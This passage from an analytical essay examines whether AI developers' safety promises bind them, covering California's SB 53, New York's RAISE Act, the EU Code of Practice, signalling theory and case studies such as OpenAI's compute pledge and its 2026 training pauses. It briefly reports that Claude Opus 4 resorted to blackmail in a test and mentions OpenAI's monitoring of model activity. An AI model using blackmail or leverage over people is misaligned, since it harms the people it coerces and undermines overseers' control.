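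OpenAI has written two policies, which keeps its stronger promises largely outside the part of SB 53 that requires compliance. But a false claim that OpenAI had followed the Preparedness Framework could still break the law as a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### New York and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will follow a similar model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A developer that crosses the Act's threshold this month therefore faces no claim under them.

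The amended RAISE Act uses the same $500 million revenue test as SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, but the act does not protect whistleblowers (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

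From January, a developer that crosses its own threshold and releases the model anyway will probably face much the same claim in New York as in California, but it will probably avoid that claim in both states if it rewrites the threshold first. New York could close that gap more easily because its Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act. The department could, for example, require developers to give notice before a weaker threshold takes effect. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) welcomes the three states' approach as a way to hold developers to their safety commitments.

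The Trump administration has tried to discourage such laws with an executive order of 11 December 2025, which sought a uniform national policy on AI in place of state rules. But an executive order cannot override a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, or a federal rule made under powers Congress has granted. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. In August, with no federal framework in place, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

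None of this had displaced SB 53 by November, when Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published advice on how California should implement it. By its own terms, however, the statute does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act directly imposes legal duties on developers, and a voluntary code gives them one way to show that they comply. Since 2 August 2025, the act has applied to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. If a model carries "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, the company must assess and reduce that risk.

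Thirteen independent experts drew up the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories can use the code's measures to show that they meet their duties. A company that does not sign has the same duties but must "demonstrate compliance through other means", in the words of the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) describes the benefit of signing as legal certainty.

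The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed as of January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

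The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model and have it recalled (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Under the act, it can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for the developer with $2 billion in revenue is $60 million, 20 times the Californian total.

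If that developer releases its model after the safeguards fail, the Commission can take action whether or not the developer signed the code, because the act imposes the duty to reduce systemic risk. If the developer did sign, it has also departed from the code, under which signatories should proceed only if they find the risks acceptable by criteria they set in advance.

Rewriting a safety threshold before exceeding it helps a developer less in Europe than in California. The European Commission can ask whether the model's risks are under control, regardless of what the developer's new framework allows. It would still have to show that the developer's assessment was inadequate, which is difficult when the science is unsettled and the EU code of practice lets companies set their own risk criteria.

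### What OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general

An official can also obtain commitments from a single company in return for something it needs. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic's. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the charitable assets of OpenAI's nonprofit parent and could have opposed the plan. They agreed not to, on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed in October, includes these:

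- In safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only its mission.
- The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's thresholds would permit it.
- The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and 21 days before it consents to a change of control or of the company's mission.
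- The company must publish the OpenAI Charter and report publicly on its progress at least once a year.

Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments, including advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The California memorandum has most of the features of an enforceable agreement that a blog post lacks. OpenAI received something in return for its promise. It made the promise to the attorney general, who recorded that he was relying on OpenAI's statements and can complain if the company breaks it. A court in San Francisco has jurisdiction over disputes, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. The memorandum also gives the Charter, which promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI,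 more legal force than OpenAI's other early statements. OpenAI has a duty to publish its principles, so it cannot simply take the Charter down, but that duty may not oblige the company to carry out every clause.

Some of the terms are still weak. For example, OpenAI agrees to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, and almost any measure could satisfy that term. The memorandum also contains no thresholds, so OpenAI would not break the agreement merely by releasing a model that crossed one of the company's own thresholds. It would break the agreement if it had denied the committee its power to stop the release, or if the directors had based their decision on profit.

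The same rules apply if OpenAI first weakens the threshold. It does not have to notify the attorney general of that change, but the committee can still block the model, and the directors still need a reason connected with the mission. Losing customers to a rival would not qualify, but preventing a reckless rival from setting the standard might. An outsider would need the board's records to tell which reason motivated the directors.

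According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had met no resistance. The same group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, a step the memorandum required within a year of the restructuring. A judge could establish a breach of that term by comparing the two boards' lists of directors.

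## What a promise signals to its audiences

Most promises about AI safety will never come before a judge or an attorney general, but people still have to decide whether to believe them. A legislator who believes a promise may drop a bill, and an engineer may take a job with the developer. The developer knows far more about its plans than they do and benefits from being believed even if it is insincere, so its words alone may be poor evidence. Economists and political scientists have worked out when such words deserve more weight.

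### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or go back on without penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, analyses a case in which an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. It shows that such messages can carry information, but how much depends on how closely the two sides' interests match.

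Suppose a regulator decides how many weeks of testing a new model needs, and only the developer knows how dangerous the model is. The developer wants some testing, since a disaster would ruin it, but always two weeks less than the regulator would choose. If the regulator believed precise reports, the developer would understate the danger every time. The regulator can still learn something from a rough report of "low" or "high" danger. A developer with a very dangerous model would not say "low", because it would then get less testing than it wants.

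A promise to hold back a dangerous model is harder to judge, because developers that mean it and developers that don't both want people to trust them. If developers risk nothing by making the promise, both kinds will make it, and nobody can use it to tell them apart.

### Costly signals

Michael Spence described a way around this problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but a degree can be good evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able people find studying easier. Less able people then decide that the degree isn't worth the effort. The signal has to be harder to send for people who lack the quality in question, not just hard for everyone.

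*Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on environmental ratings, applies Spence's condition to corporate pledges. Any company can publish a net-zero pledge, but decommissioning a coal boiler requires a change in its operations. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) applies a similar idea to AI developers with "fakeability", meaning how difficult it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for. A web page about responsibility is much easier to fake than a year of giving outside evaluators access to every model.

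In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways a government can make its intentions credible. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive upfront, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating audience costs, which they suffer only if they fail to follow through. For example, a president who makes a threat on television risks losing support at home if he backs down.

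A developer sinks costs when it builds a secure facility for its model weights. The money is gone whether or not the developer stays careful, so the expense is evidence of its present intentions but gives it little reason to stick to them. A developer ties its hands when its chief executive tells Congress that it will release nothing without an outside test. That statement does give it a reason to follow through, as long as someone would notice a breach and penalize the company. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars had often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon separated them.

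### A small model

A model with four quantities shows why a promise can be informative without being reliable:

- B is the benefit of being believed, such as new customers or a milder law.
- G is the gain from acting against the promise, such as the profit from an early release. A developer that never promised anything can also have this gain.
- A is the loss if people catch the developer breaking its promise.
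- p is the chance that they catch it.

A developer that makes a promise and then breaks it expects B + G − pA. If it acts the same way without promising, it gets G. A developer that plans to break the promise therefore makes it only if B is greater than pA. The size of G doesn't affect that choice, because the developer gets G either way.

Once it has promised, the developer already has B. Breaking the promise now adds G and costs pA on average, so it keeps its word only if pA is at least G. With B = 10, G = 30 and A = 40, the results are:

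| Chance of being caught (p) | Expected loss (pA) | Would a developer that plans to break the promise make it? | Would a developer that has promised keep its word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | Yes, because 10 is more than 8 | No, because 8 is less than 30 |
| 0.5 | 20 | No, because 10 is less than 20 | No, because 20 is less than 30 |
| 0.8 | 32 | No, because 10 is less than 32 | Yes, because 32 is more than 30 |

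When p is 0.2, the promise is worthless to its audience. When p is 0.8, insincere developers don't make the promise, and those that make it keep it. In the middle row, only sincere developers promise, yet they break their word because G can change.

Suppose p is still 0.5 but G is only 5 when the developer makes its promise. The developer gets 10 if it promises and keeps its word, and 5 if it never promises, so it promises and means it. Then demand surges or a competitor launches a better product, and G rises to 30. Breaking the promise now brings 30 at an expected loss of 20, so the developer breaks it. People who took the promise as evidence of the developer's intentions were right, but this did not protect them when its incentives changed.

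Conversely, a promise can constrain some of the developers that make it without revealing which ones. With p at 0.2, the expected loss of 8 is enough to make a developer whose G is 5 keep its promise. But developers whose G is 30 will make the same promise, and an outsider can't tell the two apart.

In this example, a promise is informative if p is above 0.25, but a developer that could gain 30 by breaking it will keep it only if p is at least 0.75. Stricter monitoring can also discourage developers from promising. When p is 0.8, a developer that expects G to be 30 will not promise, because it gets 30 by staying silent and only 10 by promising and keeping its word. A company's refusal to promise can therefore be informative too.

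A developer can also withdraw a promise openly. Everyone then notices, but the developer may lose less because it has deceived nobody. If it would lose 15 by withdrawing openly and expects to lose 20 from a secret breach, it will prefer to withdraw. An amendment clause reduces the loss from withdrawal further by warning people in advance that the promise may change. The promise then constrains the developer less, even if the clause also makes the developer more honest.

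*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies two problems for a government that promises not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. First, the gains from breaking the promise may come to outweigh a penalty that seemed large when the government made it, so an aggressive government could feign restraint and wait. Second, the government's intentions may change, because new people take office or power changes those already there. Both problems apply to companies. If a developer expects AI to multiply its revenue, a loss that would be alarming today may look minor in three years, and a new board may value the company's reputation for caution less than the old one did.

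### Do audiences punish leaders who back down?

The model assumes that breaking a promise hurts whoever made it, and most of the evidence on this comes from foreign policy. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) reports experiments embedded in surveys of American adults. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out and then kept it out. Others read that he had threatened to push the invaders back with military force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so any difference in approval of the president came from the empty threat.

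About half of the respondents disapproved of the president who had made the threat and then backed down, compared with about a third for the one who had stayed out from the start, a gap of roughly 16 percentage points. The gap was larger when the president escalated further before backing down, and it was especially large among politically active citizens. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in seven democracies, with about 3,000 attentive respondents in each. They found an effect in the same direction in every country, but on average it was about half the size of the original.

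A signal also depends on other people knowing that the speaker would be penalized for not following through. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader who considered threatening a US military base. Respondents expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. They expected nearly the same penalty for a dictator as for an elected leader.

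These experiments show that A is greater than zero, but not that pA is greater than G, which must be true for a promise to constrain anyone. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) makes a similar objection, that Tomz had not compared the penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war.

Historical cases provide less evidence of audience costs than surveys do. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoided them by keeping their threats vague. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched an earlier statement, and in these crises no public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. *Trade Rage*, a survey experiment, similarly found that Americans disapproved of a president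 who threatened to raise tariffs but generally supported backing down.

However, the absence of visible punishment is not conclusive, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty for an empty threat avoid making one. The cases that historians can observe are therefore disproportionately those in which the penalty was low. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) acknowledges this problem, though it doubts that audience costs matter much.

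Tomz studied threats to act, whereas a developer's promise not to release a model is a promise to refrain. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested a closer parallel in *Backing Out or Backing In? Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*. They found that the public also disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it. A company's audiences may be slower to act on their disapproval, because leaving an employer or replacing a supplier is harder than disapproving of a president in a survey.

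### Applying the theory to AI developers

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner brought these ideas to AI in CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023). CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. They used four mechanisms, which divide costs more finely than Fearon did and which Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, also sets out. CSET gives these examples for AI:

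- *Tying hands:* a public commitment to test and evaluate models.
- *Sunk costs:* large investments in testing facilities.
- *Installment costs*, which fall due over time: continued verification of AI systems, or tools that account for the use of chips in data centres.
- *Reducible costs*, which the sender pays first and may later recover: investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

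A public commitment to test models constrains a developer only if outsiders could discover that it had skipped the tests and would act on it. Otherwise the commitment is not a credible signal. Research on interpretable models has a different weakness as a signal, because a developer might pay for it simply to build better products.

The report's case study of language models credited Anthropic with sending a costly signal by delaying Claude's release until similar products were available. The delay was good evidence of Anthropic's priorities in 2022 because the company gave up revenue and publicity. But that was a sunk cost, so it gave Anthropic no reason to hold back in 2024, when a lead over its competitors was worth far more.

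Costly acts can also be ambiguous. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic declined to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its hacking ability, and published a 244-page system card for it. Withholding a product from most customers is expensive, but it also advertises how powerful the product is. An outsider can't easily tell how much the hacking risk and the publicity each influenced the decision.

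### Staff, customers, investors, rivals and the public

A promise reaches several audiences at once, and they differ in what they can see and what they can do about it.

Employees have the best chance of detecting a breach, because they know which tests the company ran and what the results were. They can also leave, and experienced researchers are hard to replace. Concerns inside a company can become public, as when The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings. But employees often own shares, so they also profit from an early release. Those who object most strongly may be the first to resign, leaving colleagues who are less likely to complain the next time. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, summarises a critic's case that Anthropic misled staff and early investors with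 informal assurances and that job-seekers should treat it as an ordinary frontier lab. If enough candidates believed this, Anthropic's promises would do less to attract them.

Customers can leave more easily than employees, but they see much less of what the developer does. Most care mainly about price and quality. They have more reason to check a promise about their own data than one about biological weapons, and they may even welcome a breach of the weapons promise if it gives them a better model.

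A company can lose investors' support by keeping a promise of restraint, because investors receive much of the gain from breaking it. But they also want to avoid a disaster that would destroy the value of their shares, and a sincere safety programme may reassure them.

Companies sometimes signal to investors through acts that look like sacrifices. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sam Altman would delay OpenAI's share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions". The same article said that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A company that can raise that much elsewhere gives up relatively little by delaying an offering, so the delay is weak evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices for safety.

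Rivals understand the technology and have a motive to expose a competitor's breach, but they may stay quiet if they have similar problems. Anthropic hopes that its example will start a "race to the top", in which companies press one another to be safer. But after Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test, Fortune (2025) pointed out that other developers might see the bad publicity and reveal less about their own models. Punishing a company as harshly for admitting a problem as for hiding one removes much of the incentive to be open.

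Members of the public rarely see a breach and can do little individually. They depend on journalists, researchers and watchdog groups to tell them about it, and then act as voters, customers or employees. The wording of a promise affects how well this works. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks have "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. If a threshold has no number, critics can seldom prove that a model has crossed it, however closely they watch. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recommends clearly defined commitments that the public can verify.

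### Do promises forestall regulation?

Legislators can penalize developers more heavily than any other audience can, because they can replace a promise with a law. They can also offer the largest reward by deciding that no law is necessary. Critics often say that developers make safety promises to avoid such a law.

Research on other industries shows that voluntary commitments can weaken support for strict regulation. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. When companies adopted modest voluntary environmental programmes, all three groups became less inclined to seek strict rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, which makes the finding especially relevant to joint texts such as the 2026 Accord. However, the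 experiments measured people's preferences and did not test whether legislatures dropped bills as a result.

The Accord is the best evidence for the charge in AI. Basu says it made self-regulation Washington's official response to an alarming series of safety failures. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the text only "a start". The Accord gave the administration a response to cite when it might otherwise have faced stronger demands for rules. But Congress had not been about to pass a strict safety law, and the administration had opposed state regulation since 2025, so the Accord may have made inaction more comfortable without causing it.

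Earlier promises did not prevent regulation. Three months after the companies announced the 2023 White House commitments, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In California, Scott Wiener defended his unsuccessful 2024 bill by saying it required large AI companies to do what they had already committed to doing. The promises helped his case, since a company that has publicly agreed to test its models has trouble arguing that testing is an unreasonable burden.

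There is better evidence that promises have shaped regulation. In SB 53, California legislators adopted the companies' practice of writing safety frameworks, including its main weakness, that each company sets its own thresholds. They may have chosen this design for other reasons, since the industry had lobbied against Wiener's earlier, more demanding bill. Still, the published frameworks made such a law much easier to write.

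In the model, legislators who reward promises generously attract insincere ones. With p = 0.5 and A = 40, the expected loss from a breach is 20. A benefit of B = 10 is too small to attract insincere developers, but if promising also averts a law and B rises to 25, they will promise too. Legislators who want to give voluntary measures a chance could pass the law at once and suspend it for as long as an independent auditor confirms that developers are keeping their promises. Developers would then keep the benefit only while they complied, and a breach would bring an automatic penalty.

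### Voluntary promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study voluntary promises that carry a penalty if broken. In the model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer can take precautions, which cost money and take time, or skip them and move faster. A developer that skips them risks a disaster in which it loses everything.

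If careless development is one and a half times as fast, there are three possibilities:

- When the risk of disaster is above about 78%, developers choose to be careful without any rule.
- When it is between about 33% and 78%, everyone would do better if all were careful, but developers drift towards carelessness.
- When it is below about 33%, skipping precautions is better for the group as well as for each developer.

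A penalty for all careless development helps in the middle range but can discourage useful innovation when the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore let each pair agree in advance to be careful, with a penalty only for those who agree and then cheat. The penalty slows the cheat down. Developers in the simulation can follow one of five strategies:

1. They commit and keep their word, but never punish a cheat.
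2. They commit, keep their word and punish cheats, which also slows them down.
3. They commit and then cheat.
4. They refuse to commit and skip precautions openly.
5. They refuse to commit but take precautions anyway.

Developers tend to copy strategies that are doing well. When the risk is low, most openly skip precautions. In the lower part of the middle range, developers who commit and punish cheats become the most common, and at higher risks most developers are careful without any agreement. The option to commit therefore reduces dangerous behaviour only where that behaviour does harm. But some cheats survive if punishment is inefficient. The results are similar when an outside institution imposes the penalty, though a milder penalty works less well in the middle range.

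The successful punishers take precautions only if the other developer also commits, and race if it refuses. This strategy is closer to a mutual agreement than to the unilateral pause that Anthropic promised in 2023.

The model leaves out two difficulties of real AI development. Its developers always find out who cheated, so p, the probability of detection, is effectively 1. A disaster in the model also harms only the developers, whereas a real one could kill people who had no part in the race. Counting that harm would shrink the range in which carelessness is acceptable.

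The 2026 Accord has part of the structure that Han and colleagues recommend, because several competitors agreed to the same controls and others remained free not to sign. It lacks the recommended penalty for a breach, but the signatories could add one by contract, for example with deposits that they would forfeit.

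## Whether promises have constrained spending and releases

A simulation can show when a promise would hold a developer back, but not whether one ever has. The evidence for that lies in particular decisions about computing power, staff and release dates. A promise constrained such a decision only if it passes three tests:

1. *It applied.* The wording covered the decision when the developer made it.
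2. *Keeping it was costly.* The developer gave up money, time or a lead over its rivals.
3. *It made a difference.* Without the promise, the developer would have acted differently.

The third test is the hardest because nobody can observe what the developer would otherwise have done. Comparisons can help, such as with another model at the same company or with a developer that held back without promising to. Companies accused of a breach tend to argue about the first test instead, saying that the promise did not cover the case, as OpenAI did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

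### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

The best-known promise about resources dates from July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. "Compute" means computing power, which comes from scarce and expensive chips. The statement is a commitment because it specifies an amount, a time period and an action by the company itself.

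Less than a year later the team no longer existed. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other work. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received close to 20%. They said it got a much smaller share through the quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. These sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

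OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. That summer, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), a group of senators asked the company whether it planned to honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the pledge over multiple years, and that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team's work (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, 2024).

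OpenAI is partly right about this. In its 2023 announcement, it called the Superalignment team its main bet in basic research but said that many teams would contribute, so the team's small share does not prove a breach. But it also described the team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. The 20% was for aligning superintelligence, so OpenAI cannot fairly count the compute used to filter ChatGPT's answers, which "safety work across the company" would include.

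Sam Altman loosened the wording further in a post that Dataconomy reproduces, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving safety efforts "at least 20% of the computing resources". Leaving out "secured to date" makes the promise sound far larger than the original.

The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose OpenAI had secured an amount of compute C when it made the pledge, and its compute was C in the first year of the pledge, 3C in the second, 9C in the third and 27C in the fourth, or 40C in total.

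| Reading of the pledge | Compute for alignment over four years | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of C, spread over the four years | 0.2C | 0.5% |
| 20% of C in every one of the four years | 0.8C | 2% |
| 20% of all the compute the company uses | 8C | 20% |

Altman's wording suggests the last row, which is 40 times the first. The original wording fits the first row if "compute" means a quantity of computation, and the second if it means chips, with a fifth of them set aside for four years. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team which schedule applied, and that OpenAI could have left most of the contribution until the fourth year. In the illustration, a company that waited until then could deliver the whole 0.2C with less than 1% of that year's compute.

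The four years end in July 2027, so under the reading that requires the least compute, OpenAI may still keep its promise or may have already kept it. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI has not published how much compute it had secured in July 2023 or how much it has since used for alignment.

The pledge passes the first test and probably the second, since chips given to the team were not available for products. It does badly on the third, at least during the team's short life. If the pledge had influenced the executives who set the budget, they would have needed a way to calculate the 20%, and according to Kahn's source they never gave the team one. The promise may have helped OpenAI recruit researchers, but there is little sign that it got them more chips.

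### Newer pledges of money, compute and staff

Later promises about resources have tended to be either small and easy to check or large and vague. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers. Anyone can look up who received grants, but the sum is small for companies of this size.

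Two years later the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and to what it called AI resilience. It gave no timetable and did not say how it would divide the money. American charities must file public accounts, so outsiders will be able to see what the foundation spends, but they will have more trouble judging how much of that spending reduces the risks from OpenAI's own models.

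After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI also pledged to invest more in safeguards and alignment, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The pledge is nearly impossible to check because it has no stated starting point, and in a company growing this fast, safety spending could rise every year while shrinking as a share of total spending. The signatories of the 2026 Accord must each have a team overseeing model safety by 31 December, but they did not agree on a minimum team size.

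The most useful recent figure comes from a disclosure rather than a pledge. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors. The resemblance to the figure in its 2023 pledge is a coincidence. The new percentage is relative to the compute used to run the monitored models, which is only part of what the company uses. But OpenAI stated what this percentage is a share of, which it did not do clearly for the pledge. To make a compute pledge checkable, a developer would have to state it as a fixed quantity, list the work that counts, set yearly amounts and let an auditor see the records.

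### Safety reports that came late or not at all

A promise to publish a safety report costs much less to keep than a promise of compute, but three developers had trouble over such documents within a few months of each other in 2025.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March and opened it to free users of the Gemini app within days. It did not publish a model card until 16 April, 22 days after the release. The first version was six pages long, and Google added more about its tests for dangerous capabilities on 28 April. Tulsee Doshi, a Google executive, said the company considered the model an "experimental" release, had already tested it for safety, and would publish a card when it made the model generally available.

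That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish its safety reports on a set timetable. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute had examined Gemini 2.5.

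The parliamentarians were right that "experimental" is a poor excuse. The White House commitments of 2023 cover significant public releases, and this release was one by any ordinary standard. But neither those commitments nor the Seoul text sets a deadline, so it is hard to call a report that came three weeks late a clear breach. The late report still failed to serve the promise's purpose, which is to inform people about a model while they decide whether and how to use it. Publishing on time would have taken Google little extra work, because by its own account it had already done the tests. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published the model card the same day. Criticism may have contributed to this, though the EU's rules on documenting such models also applied by then.

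OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. The company said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get its own card. In 2023, OpenAI had described system cards as "a key part" of its approach to accountability (TechCrunch, 2025). Two months before the release, it had said in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it remained committed to the promises it made at earlier summits.

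Whether that answer holds depends on the unclear scope clause in the White House text. GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when it signed in 2023, but by April 2025 the company had stronger models for difficult reasoning. If the clause compares new models with the best available at their release, the promise did not apply. If it compares them with the models of 2023, OpenAI broke a promise it could have kept with little effort. It did publish some test results for GPT-4.1 a month later, on a web page covering several of its models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that such commitments are "ultimately voluntary", so each company decides whether and when to publish a card. That fairly describes how companies behave, but a company that has told governments it will publish is less free, morally, to withhold a card than one that never did.

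xAI has the weakest defence of the three. At Seoul it had promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit. What it published on 10 February 2025, as the summit opened, was an eight-page draft that applied only to future models not yet in development. xAI said it would issue a revised version within three months. The Midas Project noticed in May that the date had passed, and xAI offered no public explanation.

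On 9 July xAI released Grok 4, again without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company, said xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it did not publish the results at the time. xAI published the finished framework and a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August.

xAI set the deadline itself, so the promise clearly applied, but it did not stop the company from releasing a major model while the framework was overdue. xAI published the framework three weeks after signing the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which requires one. The framework may therefore not show that the Seoul promise had any effect, even though a company so reluctant to document its safety work might have written none without that promise.

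If these companies failed to keep easy promises, they apparently expected to lose very little by it. That is a reason to doubt their more demanding promises, but not a decisive one, because a company that is careless about publication dates may still take a rule about biological weapons seriously.

### Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's open model

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is better evidence that a promise can affect what a company does. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. In one of Anthropic's trials, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the policy's threshold,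 and it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen questions and answers for weapons content, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. A prototype of the classifiers that Anthropic tested a few months earlier added almost 24% to the cost of running the model and slightly increased the number of harmless requests it refused.

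On the same day, Anthropic followed its policy in releasing a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. If the company had only wanted to look careful at a big launch, it might have applied the stricter safeguards to both models or settled for cheaper ones. A careful company without a policy might have made the same decision, but it would have had less reason to build the stricter safeguards before it had a model that needed them.

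The promise therefore passes all three tests reasonably well as a constraint on how Anthropic released the model. It caused no delay that outsiders could see. Anthropic had also relaxed the ASL-3 security rules just before the release, which made the standard easier to meet.

OpenAI provides a smaller example. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, saying that the company needed more time for safety tests. OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework still required it to test fine-tuned versions of models whose weights it planned to release. The company trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, found that it stayed below the "High" threshold, and released the original in August. The rule applied, but the delay lasted only weeks and the model was free, so OpenAI gave up little revenue. Altman explained that nobody can recall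 weights after their release, which would be a good reason to wait even without a framework.

### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

The first large test of a promise to stop development came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for hacking ability, "High" and "Critical". A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

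OpenAI restricted its work several times between July and September, and it did not always give the framework as the reason:

| When | What OpenAI stopped or held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | Runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access; for two weeks, reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Time to secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
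| From 7 August | Internal work with its coming model Astra that did not meet new security requirements | The model might be Critical under the framework |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Need for more evidence of alignment and working safeguards |
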